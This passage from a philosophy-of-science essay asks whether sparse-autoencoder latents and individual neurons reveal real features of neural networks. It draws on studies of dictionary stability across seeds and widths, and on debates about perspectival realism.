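Using embedding models limits what the tests show about features. An embedding is the model's final output, so no later layer processes it and researchers cannot test a latent by its effect on next-token predictions. Peng and colleagues test whether latents recur and match human categories, which does not show that a network uses them in a computation. They suggest repeating the tests on activations from inside language models, where comparisons across seeds already show that a substantial set of features recurs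 and a good many others do not.

### Making dictionaries agree

Some researchers treat instability as a fault that better training could correct. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, propose to measure agreement between two dictionaries of width $m$ by

$$\frac{1}{m} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lvert d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)} \rvert$$

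where $\pi$ runs over all the ways of pairing the latents one to one. The result is the average cosine similarity under the best pairing, ignoring signs. For TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents trained on Pythia 160M, it was about 0.80. The figure shows what is attainable and not what is typical, because the researchers tried many settings for each design and kept the ones with the most agreement across three seeds.

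The measure appears to track something meaningful. When a language model rated how closely the descriptions of paired latents matched on a scale from 1 to 10, pairs with a similarity above about 0.58 averaged 8.3, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. Average similarity also rose with frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common.

With artificial data, Song and colleagues could compare dictionaries with the true features as well as with each other. Two TopK dictionaries of the correct width converged on each other as they converged on the true features. With 160 latents for 80 features, however, the dictionaries' average similarity was 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other. When a dictionary has more latents than there are features, several latents can approximate the same feature well, and training with different seeds produces different ones.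 Low agreement between dictionaries therefore does not show that their latents are false.

Studies disagree about which designs are the most stable. Song and colleagues got the most agreement from TopK dictionaries, but Paulo and Belrose found more with older designs that penalise total activation strength, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In GPT-2, 81% of latents were stable in a dictionary of the older kind, against 52% in a TopK dictionary with a similar L0, though the older one reconstructed its input less accurately. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Song and colleagues average over all latents, including the many rarely active ones in their standard dictionaries.

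Instability also occurs in dictionaries for image models. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on these models, changing only the seed between runs. For TopK dictionaries trained on DINOv2, the average similarity between paired latents was about 0.5. As a first approximation, they interpret this to mean that half of the concepts stayed and half were replaced, although a moderate change in every latent would give the same average.

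Their remedy is to limit where the directions can point. Each direction must be a weighted average of activations from the data, with non-negative weights that add up to one, so it lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains those activations. A relaxed version, which lets directions fall slightly outside this shape, reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary dictionaries and was much more stable.

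Such a limit may well help dictionaries find real features, but it also makes agreement less surprising. In the extreme case, two researchers who use the same fixed list of random directions will agree perfectly and learn nothing from their agreement. A shared starting point can have a similar effect by accident. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which may explain some of the agreement that others found between those dictionaries.

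Gerasimov and colleagues instead let the dictionaries vary before selecting what they had in common. They pooled latents from several seeds, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the ones most likely to recur. After a little more training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary. This method is closer to the spirit of Wimsatt's argument, because the agreement came before the selection. But the extra training turned some latents towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction and are not just accidents of a seed.

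### Realism about the shared latents

A perspectival realist might respond by being a realist only about the latents that recur. But "recur" usually means "has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7", and nobody has derived that number from a theory of features. Leask and colleagues chose their cutoffs by exploring their own dictionaries. When Peng and colleagues matched latents between their two embedding models by activity, about 11,000 of 131,072 passed a cutoff of 0.7 and 27,000 passed one of 0.5.

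A similarity of 0.7 is far too high to be due to chance. Among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space, the closest to any given direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.15. But two latents with a similarity of 0.7 are still far from identical. The angle between them is about 46 degrees, and since $0.7^2 = 0.49$, about half of each latent's squared length is at right angles to the other.

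It follows that matching at this level cannot mean being the same feature. Identity is transitive: if A is the same thing as B, and B is the same thing as C, then A is the same thing as C. Two latents that each have a similarity of 0.7 to a third can have a similarity to each other as low as

$$2 \times 0.7^2 - 1 = -0.02$$

which puts them at slightly more than a right angle. A latent that persists across widths could in principle have matches in two wider dictionaries that are nothing like each other. In practice the close matches are often much closer than the cutoff requires, but a realist should say that a match is evidence of a common feature and not that it is what having a common feature consists in.

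The existence of a common core does not depend on the exact cutoff. In Paulo and Belrose's data, most latents were clearly on one side or the other, and trained GPT-2 had many more stable latents than random GPT-2 over a wide range of cutoffs. The edge of the core does move with the cutoff, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge for both of theirs, but the core can exist without a sharp boundary, as a mountain does. A claim such as "the network has exactly this many shared features" therefore has to include the cutoff.

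A rule that only shared latents are real would also be biased towards common features. A network might have a feature for a rarely used language, but dictionaries might seldom agree on a latent for it because they are trained on so few examples of that language. The recovery principle and the artificial data of Song and colleagues both imply that unshared latents can be correct. Realists can therefore treat recurrence as a reason to believe that a latent is real without treating a lack of recurrence as a reason to believe that it isn't.

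Researchers could use interventions to choose a cutoff that does not rest on geometry alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends that researchers report stability across seeds and describe latents as belonging to "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features". It also lists three tests for a latent: whether removing it removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the corresponding behaviour, and whether its effects are limited to that concept. Researchers could apply these tests to latents with different degrees of recurrence. If the pass rate rose sharply at some level of similarity, that level would be a principled cutoff. If it rose gradually, realists would do better to set no cutoff and let their confidence in a latent rise with its recurrence. Gerasimov and colleagues'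 experiment, which removed stable and unstable latents, is a start, but it compared whole groups at fixed cutoffs, so it cannot show which pattern holds.

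## Whether the agreeing methods are independent

Finding the same latent in several dictionaries should raise confidence in it only to the extent that the dictionaries' errors are independent. Hacking's case for dense bodies works because electron and fluorescence microscopes would produce false dots for different reasons, whereas five electron microscopes of the same make could all produce the same false dots.

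### What five agreeing dictionaries are worth

Suppose a researcher, before looking at any dictionary, gives odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% probability) to the claim that a network represents base64 digits differently from base64 letters. The researcher then trains five dictionaries and finds a latent for base64 digits in each. Suppose also that the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of each finding, is 3 for every dictionary. This means the researcher is three times as likely to find the latent if the claim is true as if it is false.

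The findings are independent if, once we settle whether the claim is true, knowing what one dictionary contains does not help us predict what another contains. The researcher can then multiply the ratios:

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 3^5 = \frac{243}{4} \approx 61$$

The odds are now about 61 to 1, a probability of 98%. But suppose that the five dictionaries share one source of error, so that either all of them contain the latent or none does, whether or not the claim is true. Then four of the five findings add nothing:

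$$\frac{1}{4} \times 3 = \frac{3}{4}$$

The odds are 3 to 4, or 43%, and the claim is still more likely to be false than true.

Real dictionaries probably fall in between. Suppose that the latent always appears if the claim is true and appears in a third of dictionaries if it is false, which again gives a ratio of 3. Suppose also that, if the claim is false, a common defect has a 10% chance of putting the latent in every dictionary, and that the dictionaries otherwise err independently. Five agreeing dictionaries then give odds of about 2.5 to 1. A thousand would hardly raise the odds further, because they would have at least a 10% chance of agreeing even if the claim were false. A single finding with a ratio of 3 from a method without the defect would triple the odds. Nobody has measured these probabilities for real dictionaries, but even a small chance of a common defect matters more than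 the number of dictionaries.

### What dictionaries of different widths share

Researchers who change only the width keep the same text, loss, encoder design and assumption that an activation is a sum of directions. An error from any of these could recur at every width.

The blog post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…* considers a language model whose training data left out Wikipedia, and a dictionary trained on that model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The dictionary might well have a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, because this helps compress the activations, even though there was no reason for the model to develop a direction for it during training. A wider dictionary trained on the same text would probably have the latent too. The post proposes a test that does not rely on that text, in which someone tries to tell five real latents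 from five made-up directions using the model's weights and a few individual prompts.

The encoder is another common source of error. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, showed that each design builds in assumptions about how a network arranges concepts. In their description, an encoder first computes a weighted sum for each latent, which gives a list $v$. It then replaces $v$ with the nearest list in a permitted set $S$:

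$$f(x) = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \lVert \pi - v \rVert_2^2$$

For ReLU, $S$ contains every list without negative entries. For TopK, it contains only those in which at most $k$ entries are above zero.

The permitted set limits which activations a latent can pick out. A ReLU latent is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. If a network marked three concepts by strengths of 1, 2 and 3 along a single direction, no ReLU latent could be active on the middle one alone, however many latents there were. With TopK, only the $k$ most active latents stay on for each input, so they can separate some concepts that ReLU latents cannot, provided the concepts lie at different angles. But $k$ is the same for every input, which amounts to assuming that every concept needs the same number of latents. A yes-or-no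 concept may need only one direction, while the days of the week lie around a circle, which takes at least two directions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data and then on real activations. Each design missed concepts that did not fit its assumptions. A new design, which they built to allow for both kinds of concept, found some that the others had missed. They conclude that dictionaries of different designs are "not interchangeable". So a latent found by both ReLU and TopK is better evidence than one found by ReLU at two widths, because the two designs have different weaknesses. But both designs add up directions, so their agreement cannot test whether the network represents things that way.

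### Splitting that follows from the loss

Sometimes the loss alone guarantees that dictionaries will agree. Dorrell derives such a case from the standard loss, whose minimum rules out any latent that is active only when another one is. A simple version of the derivation uses two latents. Let $z_1$ be the strength of a latent for base64 and $z_2$ the strength of a latent for base64 digits, with directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ of length one at an angle $\theta$. The digit latent is active only when the base64 latent is. For a small number $\varepsilon$, we can shift part of the base64 direction into the digit latent:

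$$z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 = (z_1 - \varepsilon z_2)\,d_1 + z_2\,(d_2 + \varepsilon d_1)$$

The reconstruction stays the same. No strength becomes negative if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, because $z_1$ is above zero whenever $z_2$ is. The new digit direction has a length of about $1 + \varepsilon\cos\theta$, so we have to shrink it back to one and increase the digit latent's strength by the same factor. If $\mu_2$ is the average of $z_2$ over the training data, the average total strength changes by about

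$$-\varepsilon\mu_2 + \varepsilon\mu_2\cos\theta = -\varepsilon\mu_2(1 - \cos\theta)$$

This is negative unless the two directions are identical, so the shift lowers the penalty without worsening the reconstruction. The original dictionary therefore did not minimise the loss.

Training can keep changing the base64 latent until it no longer activates on digits, which lowers the penalty, as happened with the blue-square latent. The dictionary then has one latent for digits and another for "base64 except digits", a pattern researchers call feature absorption. If every kind of base64 text gets its own latent, the result is feature splitting.

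Dorrell's condition also covers latents that can be active separately. For any two latents, it implies that

$$\min_{z_1 = 0} \frac{z_2}{\mu_2} \;\le\; 1 - \cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{z_1 = 0} \frac{z_2}{\mu_2}$$

where the minimum and maximum run over the inputs on which latent 1 is inactive. Unrelated latents meet this condition easily, because one is sometimes absent and sometimes strong while the other is off. For base64 and its digits, both ends of the range are zero, so $\cos\theta$ would have to be 1.

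The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a minimum. The derivation assumes that each activation gets the best possible strengths, which a real encoder only approximates. Even so, when Dorrell checked about 3,700 of the more active latents in a GPT-2 dictionary on the kind of text used to train it, none of the roughly 14 million pairs violated the condition.

Suppose five standard dictionaries all have specific base64 latents and none has a general one. The loss would produce this pattern whether or not the network has a general base64 feature. The likelihood ratio for "the network has no general base64 feature" is therefore close to 1, so the agreement among the five dictionaries barely changes the odds.

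Another recurring pattern has a similar origin. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that dictionaries of Gemma 2 contain latents active on 10–50% of inputs that come in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The pairs disappeared when the encoder allowed negative strengths. Dorrell shows that if strengths cannot be negative, two opposite latents are the best way to encode a single quantity that is active more than half the time, even if many more latents are available. Allowing negative strengths revealed that the pairs came from the encoder, which changing the width would not have done.

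### Curved shapes in the activations

Researchers can also look for structure without training a dictionary. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire. They wrote sentences that varied mainly in one respect, such as the day of the week, a temperature, an age or a colour. They then recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19 and applied principal component analysis. Similar values lay next to one another along smooth curves and surfaces, and the days of the week formed a loop.

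When a sentence template varies only the temperature, this analysis has little else to pick up, so the pictures alone are modest evidence. Bhalla and colleagues also intervened by moving activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. The experiment used no dictionary, so no choice of width, L0 or sparsity penalty could have produced this result.

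Bhalla and colleagues then tested how a dictionary represents such a shape, using artificial activations of 128 numbers each, made from known shapes. They gave the dictionary 512 latents and varied how many could be active at once. When about four could be active, a small group of latents covered each shape together, much as two axes cover a sheet of graph paper. With fewer, the dictionary broke the shapes into pieces. With more, it spread each shape over many overlapping latents, which they call dilution.

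Dictionaries of real networks also show dilution. In an example from Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a latent labeled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the temperature curve, and a latent for extreme heat at the other.

Both the curve and the latents show that the network registers cold and heat, but the curve represents them as parts of one scale, while the latents represent each region of the scale as a separate item. If the scale is the better description, five dictionaries with a cold-weather latent all correctly show that the network registers cold, but inferring from them that cold is a separate feature would be the same mistake in each case. Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that dictionaries from different training runs sometimes differ only because they divide one curve at different places, as with the circle of dates. When they grouped latents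 that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, the groups recovered the known shapes in the artificial data and revealed others in Llama. The dictionaries therefore contain information about the curves that no single latent does.

### Individual neurons

Neurons allow a comparison that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of dictionary width, because the network has a fixed number of them. Researchers turned to dictionaries after finding neurons hard to interpret. In the one-layer model Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had given up on neurons too early.

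Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, audited neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These figures are preliminary and depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. For example, one neuron grew during training from detecting the letters "iy" to detecting "diy" and then "do it yourself", which could count as one job or several. Studying neurons avoids the need to choose a width, but one must still choose how to count jobs. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

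Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, in versions that differed in size by up to 300 times. Small versions had a neuron for cars in general, and larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. This looks like feature splitting, and a sparse autoencoder cannot have caused it. But this comparison is between different networks, whereas the base64 dictionaries describe a single network. It does not show that the smaller networks had hidden features for the kinds of car that the larger ones distinguish.

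Cammarata's colleagues tested the idea more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its neurons on each token. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what made each neuron active and what its activity affected. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the rest, though they accept that some have several unrelated roles. AI agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these to tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy.

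One model is a small sample, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Among Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. So even if each neuron has a short description, an account of how a large model handles one token may be very long.

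In Anthropic's study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. They read these contributions with the J-lens, a tool for identifying the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The J-lens averages Jacobians (tables of how small changes in one set of numbers affect another) over many positions in text (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Shone and Dunlap checked their readings by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

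A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention the name. The 1% is not directly comparable with Cammarata's figures, because a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions but never at once.

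### Where neurons and latents agree

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with latents directly. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the right verb form, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". The researchers kept the neurons or latents that most influenced the choice, set the others to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference remained. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, and circuits of neurons were as small and accurate as circuits of latents.

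Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the output of a whole block of neurons, which mixes their contributions together. Measuring the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap. Several studies that agreed neurons were a poor unit had therefore shared a source of error, so the independence condition applies to the case against neurons as well as to the case for latents.

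Arora and colleagues also repeated a case study in which other researchers had used transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that learn to reproduce what a block of neurons computes. The model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. As in the transcoder study, they found an intermediate step that represents the state. They found it in small sets of neurons, and changing those neurons changed the answer. Comparing neurons with transcoder features is closer to Hacking's two microscopes than comparing two dictionaries, because neurons do not come from a sparsity penalty. However, the original study used a different language model, so the agreement is better evidence about how such models solve the problem than about the features of one network.

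The methods disagree more about superposition, the hypothesis that led researchers to dictionaries. Cammarata thinks it was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that both sides may be right about different parts of a network. Superposition would occur in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, but not in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. A study of neurons and a dictionary of the residual stream would then describe different things. But Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries on neuron activations, so their account still conflicts with the neuron studies, unless their one-layer model is unlike the larger ones.

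Successful steering does not show which unit of analysis is right. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, though neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The neuron studies should not all count as separate evidence either. Cammarata is an author of Tigges and colleagues' paper, and both studies come from the same company. Many studies of neurons and of latents also rely on language models to write or judge descriptions, so a bias in those judgements could affect both kinds of study. Interventions that change the model's output without using such descriptions, as in the verb and state-capital experiments, are less exposed to this problem. Most of the claims the methods agree on are modest, such as that a model identifies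 the state before naming its capital. The methods do not agree on a list of features or on what the basic units are, so multiplying likelihood ratios across methods is legitimate for the modest claims but not for any particular dictionary's list.

### Two perspectives or two settings

So far, "perspective" has meant a dictionary together with the choices that produced it. *Perspectival Instruments* (Creţu 2022) distinguishes two more demanding senses. A broad perspective is something like a research tradition, with its accepted claims, equipment and standards of justification. A narrow perspective is the working stance of a scientist or group, including their background knowledge and beliefs about how far to trust their instruments.

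Dictionaries of different widths belong to the same broad perspective and usually to the same narrow one, since a researcher can train both with the same beliefs about what a latent is and how the encoder works. They are better described as two settings of one instrument. These settings can differ in distortion as well as magnification, because a narrow dictionary can mix features together as well as blur them.

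Researchers who study neurons and those who train dictionaries hold different narrow perspectives, because they disagree about whether a network's activations must be disentangled before anyone can interpret them. They still share a broad perspective, since they study the same kinds of model, intervene in similar ways and accept effects on the output as evidence. Agreement between the two groups is stronger evidence than agreement between dictionaries of different widths, but it would not reveal a mistake common to the whole tradition.

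Creţu holds that an instrument's results can depend on a perspective without being relative to it. C. T. R. Wilson invented the cloud chamber in 1911 to study atmospheric phenomena. Other physicists adopted it to study subatomic particles, and in 1932 Carl Anderson published a cloud chamber photograph of the positron. The photographs kept their significance even as scientists' standards of objectivity changed. Dictionary learning, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in 1996 to model how brains process images, has also moved between fields, and it carried over the assumption that a few components add up to the whole.

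That assumption creates a problem Creţu discusses, in which the theory behind an instrument is also the theory under test. Researchers have taken the success of dictionaries as support for the view that networks represent features as directions, but a dictionary can only describe an activation as a sum of directions. For such cases, Allan Franklin and colleagues proposed in 1989 that scientists calibrate the instrument against one they already trust, by measuring something whose theory overlaps with neither instrument's. Most artificial tests of dictionaries do not meet this standard, because researchers make the data by adding up a few directions. Bhalla and colleagues' tests with curved shapes come closer, and in them the dictionary kept a shape together only when the number of active latents was about right.

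## Whether the defended view is still perspectival

The claims about networks that have held up best are modest claims tested by intervention, such as the claim that a network uses a certain direction when it predicts Arabic text. These claims do not mention dictionaries, and an ordinary realist can believe all of them. Perspectival realists who retreat to such claims to escape instrumentalism and relativism can therefore still be accused of being ordinary realists under another name.

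### Relational and dispositional readings

A thing has an intrinsic property regardless of how it relates to other things, and a relational property only in relation to them. Amiens can be both north of Paris and south of London without contradiction because "north of" is relational. In 2005 Alexander Rueger used this idea to reconcile models of flowing water. The models conflict if they ascribe incompatible intrinsic properties to the water, but Rueger took each model to describe how the water looks from one perspective. One could likewise say that the network has one base64 latent relative to a width of 512 and three relative to a width of 4,096.

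*Ecological Perspectivism* (Malavolta e Silva, Moreira de Carvalho and Sabadin Ferreira, 2025) presents a recent relational view, on which science gives knowledge of affordances, the interactions that reality makes possible for someone with particular instruments and abilities. Researchers who can edit a network's activations might then learn from a latent what they can do with the network. But facts about affordances are true for everyone. For example, it is true for both an adult and a baby that the adult can climb a certain step and the baby cannot.

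Chakravartty thinks that Rueger's reading is promising but vague, and proposes that models describe dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. For example, salt is soluble, but it will not dissolve in saturated water or in a strong enough electromagnetic field. It dissolves in some conditions and not in others, which is true from every perspective. This description is simpler than saying that salt is soluble from one perspective and insoluble from another. Chakravartty also disagrees with Rueger about what kind of property a disposition is. We describe solubility by mentioning water, but salt in a dry jar is still soluble, so the disposition can be intrinsic to the salt.

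Chemists can also explain salt's disposition by the forces within and between molecules. Chakravartty calls the facts in such an explanation categorical, but does not require them. Experiments establish that light produces wave-like effects in certain detectors even if nobody can explain why it behaves differently in others.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether this kind of realism is distinctly perspectival. For dictionaries, the answer depends on whether all the choices that make up a perspective can be treated as conditions, like the saturation of the water.

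### Dictionaries as dispositions of the activations

They can. Let $X$ be a set of recorded activations, $m$ the width, $k$ the L0 setting and $s$ the random seed. If the rest of the training procedure stays fixed, training gives a dictionary

$$D = \mathrm{Train}(X;\, m, k, s)$$

The fact that these activations yield this dictionary at this width and L0 is non-perspectival. The choice of text is already part of $X$. The same procedure produces the narrow dictionary with one base64 latent and the wider one with three under different conditions, and someone who prefers one has no reason to deny that the other exists.

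When the seed varies, the disposition becomes probabilistic. One could say that GPT-2's activations are strongly disposed to yield the latents that Gerasimov and colleagues called stable and only weakly disposed to yield the unstable ones. An ordinary realist can therefore accept that dictionaries are unstable as well as varied.

One could object that such facts are trivial. The training procedure can run on any table of numbers, and even a random network's activations can yield interpretable latents. If "these activations yield this dictionary" is also true of random data, it is hard to see why it should count as knowledge of what a network has learned.

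The objection is right about facts of this form in general, but particular ones can still be informative. Everything behaves in some way when dropped in water, yet it is worth knowing that salt dissolves and sand does not. Chakravartty suggests that someone who asks "What is water?" is usually asking, implicitly, which dispositions matter in one set of circumstances as opposed to another. The useful question about a dictionary is similarly what the trained network's activations yield that a random network's do not. A large share of stable latents distinguishes the two well, since a randomly initialised GPT-2 yielded far fewer, but the mere presence of interpretable latents does not.

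Even an informative fact about $X$ is only about how the activations respond when a dictionary is trained on them. A claim about features must be about a disposition of the network itself. Let $F(x)$ be the network's output when the activation at some layer is $x$, and let $d$ be the direction of the Arabic latent. The relevant disposition is how the output changes from $F(x)$ to $F(x - a\,d)$ when a researcher removes an amount $a$ of that direction. Since $d$ is a list of numbers, anyone who has it can run this test without the dictionary it came from.

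The triviality objection applies here too, because removing almost any direction from almost any network will change its output somehow. The effect that needs explaining is a specific one that removing comparable random directions does not produce, such as worse predictions for Arabic with little change elsewhere. Researchers who have made that comparison know something about the network that is both non-trivial and non-perspectival.

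Networks also differ from light in that researchers already have all the categorical facts about them, namely the weights. But a list of billions of multiplications does not explain an effect on Arabic the way molecular forces explain why salt dissolves. Researchers look for features partly to find such an explanation, and dispositional facts alone do not provide one.

The dispositional reading also leaves out some of what researchers want to know. A dispositional realist can consistently say of the rival accounts of the XOR network that its activity fits one procedure when matched in one way and another procedure when matched in another. But this leaves open which procedure the network follows. An ordinary realist could reply, without appealing to perspectives, that the answer is unknown or that the question is too vague to have one.

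Rueger (2016), in *Perspectival realism and incompatible models*, concedes much of this. Perspectivists can secure the realist part of their view only by relating the models to one another, and scientific realists have long done the same. These relations are typically limits. For example, Newton's formula for momentum approximates Einstein's at speeds far below that of light. But Rueger suggests that such relations contain a narrower notion of perspective, which is an explicit part of the models.

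The recovery principle of Peng and colleagues has something like this structure, because width is a variable in it. This is a legitimate sense of "perspective", but an ordinary realist can also represent such a perspective as a variable in an equation.

### Massimi's lawlike dependencies

Massimi's 2022 book, *Perspectival Realism*, gives perspectives a larger role. Massimi asks how communities of scientists with different histories, instruments and standards come to have reliable knowledge of the same world. Part of the answer is that nature contains lawlike dependencies, such as the relation between a nucleus's make-up and its stability, or between greenhouse gas emissions and global warming. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, these dependencies do not change with models, concepts or perspectives. But which of them count as laws of nature depends on perspective,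 because communities apply different standards of simplicity and strength.

Massimi's realism is about phenomena, which she defines as stable events that are modally robust. Lawlike dependencies make an event stable, and it is modally robust if scientists could infer it under many experimental and theoretical circumstances. Ritchie (2023), in *Perspectival Realism by Michela Massimi*, gives the example of isotopes, which are versions of an element with different numbers of neutrons. Some scientists sampled the air from balloons, while others studied rocks and meteorites with methods such as X-ray crystallography. Together they found a consistent pattern in how common each isotope is, which the shell model of the nucleus later helped to explain. Philosophers traditionally use the term "secondary quality" for properties like colour that depend partly on perceivers. Massimi applies it to modal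 robustness because modal robustness depends partly on what communities can infer.

Kinds depend more on people. For Massimi, a natural kind is an open-ended grouping of phenomena that communities have put together over time. The phenomena must display real dependencies, so the grouping is not arbitrary. "Ether" failed as a kind term because the phenomena it was meant to group were not connected in this way. But the dependencies can leave some freedom in how to group phenomena. Ritchie's example is heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron. Someone interested in atomic structure has good reason to count it as water. A biologist may prefer not to, since it is poisonous, and it also boils at a higher temperature than ordinary water.

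The effect of removing a network's Arabic direction would be a lawlike dependency. The model's identifying the state before it names the capital is a candidate for a phenomenon, since researchers have inferred it from neurons and from transcoders, though in different language models. "Base64 feature" would be a kind term, and its boundaries might be partly up to researchers.

### Realist only where it is not perspectival

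Maria Panagiotatou and Stathis Psillos, who wrote the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, think that Massimi has divided the view into two parts without uniting them. Psillos is also the philosopher whose three commitments define ordinary realism. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Lawlike dependencies are what make Massimi's view realist.
2. Lawlike dependencies do not depend on perspective.
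3. So the view is realist only where it is not perspectival.
4. The parts that do depend on perspective, such as the choice of which phenomena to group into a kind, are compatible with the view that scientists construct kinds instead of discovering them.
5. So where the view is perspectival, it need not be realist.

They add that phenomena must be independent of perspective too, because stable events count as phenomena insofar as they display lawlike dependencies. This does not follow, because Massimi also holds that an event is a phenomenon only if people can infer it from their data. She accepts that the events would be the same without us, but her definition makes phenomena depend partly on people. It is less clear whether it should. Ritchie is puzzled that Massimi makes the modal side of phenomena depend on inference at all, since the lawlike dependencies already settle what would happen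 under different conditions. It would be more natural to say that communities discover parts of those dependencies.

The numbered argument describes well where the realism comes from. It does not show that the combination is unstable, because a position can have two parts that do different jobs. A court's verdict depends on what the defendant did and on rules of evidence that people made, and nobody concludes from this that there are no verdicts. But if ordinary realists accept both parts, the combination is not an alternative to their view.

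The division is slightly different for features. The independence and truth theses are realist and don't involve perspectives. According to the plurality thesis, researchers gain knowledge from several dictionaries, which an ordinary realist can accept but an instrumentalist must reject. According to the situatedness thesis, no dictionary gives a complete description independent of the choices behind it. Ordinary realism doesn't require accepting or rejecting this thesis, which could be false if the assumptions of Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem hold. A perspectival realist about features is therefore an ordinary realist who also accepts situatedness, whose truth is an open question about networks.

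### Potochnik's cross-cutting classifications

One might avoid this result by making the view more perspectival. In *Perspectival Realism* (2023), a critical notice of Massimi's book of the same title, Angela Potochnik asks why we should expect communities with different perspectives to end up with the same kinds. Potochnik cites Helen Longino's study of aggression research. Behavioural geneticists, molecular geneticists and neuroscientists each define aggression differently, to suit their tools and aims, and they continue to do so. The different definitions seem to help each field, so the fields may be under no pressure to settle on one.

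Such classifications can cut across one another, meaning that two classes overlap but neither contains the other. Potochnik suggests that in such cases scientists may know patterns that hold across phenomena alike in some respects but not others, rather than kinds whose members fully belong together. She says it is an empirical question whether different classifications pick out the same kinds.

For dictionaries, one could investigate it with a simple measurement. Let $A$ be the set of inputs on which a latent in one dictionary is active, and $B$ the set for a latent in another. The overlap

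$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

is 1 if one set contains the other and 0 if they have nothing in common. If the wide dictionary's base64 digit latent is active only on tokens that also activate the narrow dictionary's base64 latent, the overlap is 1, and the two classifications are a coarse and a fine version of the same thing. For two dictionaries that divide the circle of dates at different points, by contrast, the latent for January and the latent for mid-January to mid-February have an overlap of about a half. Values near 0 and 1 would favour a single hierarchy of features. Many intermediate values that persisted with better training would favour Potochnik's picture.

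Intermediate values alone would not refute ordinary realism, though. In the dates example, both dictionaries divide the same circle, and a realist can say that the network represents that circle. Potochnik's view would be harder for an ordinary realist to accommodate if the different classifications had no common shape behind them. Even then, each pattern would be a fact about the network, and she presents the proposal as a form of realism. But she also mentions a more radical possibility, that whether something exists and what it is may have answers only relative to certain assumptions and purposes. That would conflict with the independence thesis.

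### Chang's perspectival ontology

Hasok Chang embraces the radical possibility. In *Pragmatism, Perspectivism, and the Historicity of Science* (2020), he distinguishes three layers of perspectivism. In the shallowest layer, people express the same content in different ways, as with the Newtonian and Lagrangian versions of mechanics. In the second, different perspectives highlight different aspects of one object, just as an object casts different shadows in different directions. Chang accepts that this second layer is compatible with standard realism, because one could combine enough shadows into a true picture of the object.

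Chang defends the deepest layer, the claim that science has no such object to start from. Someone who studies shadows already knows what a three-dimensional object is, but scientists studying the universe have no equivalent knowledge, because they can think about nature only through concepts and have more than one system of concepts to choose from. So ontology, the account of what exists, is perspectival. Different perspectives may be impossible to translate into one another, and each good one offers a true account worth keeping.

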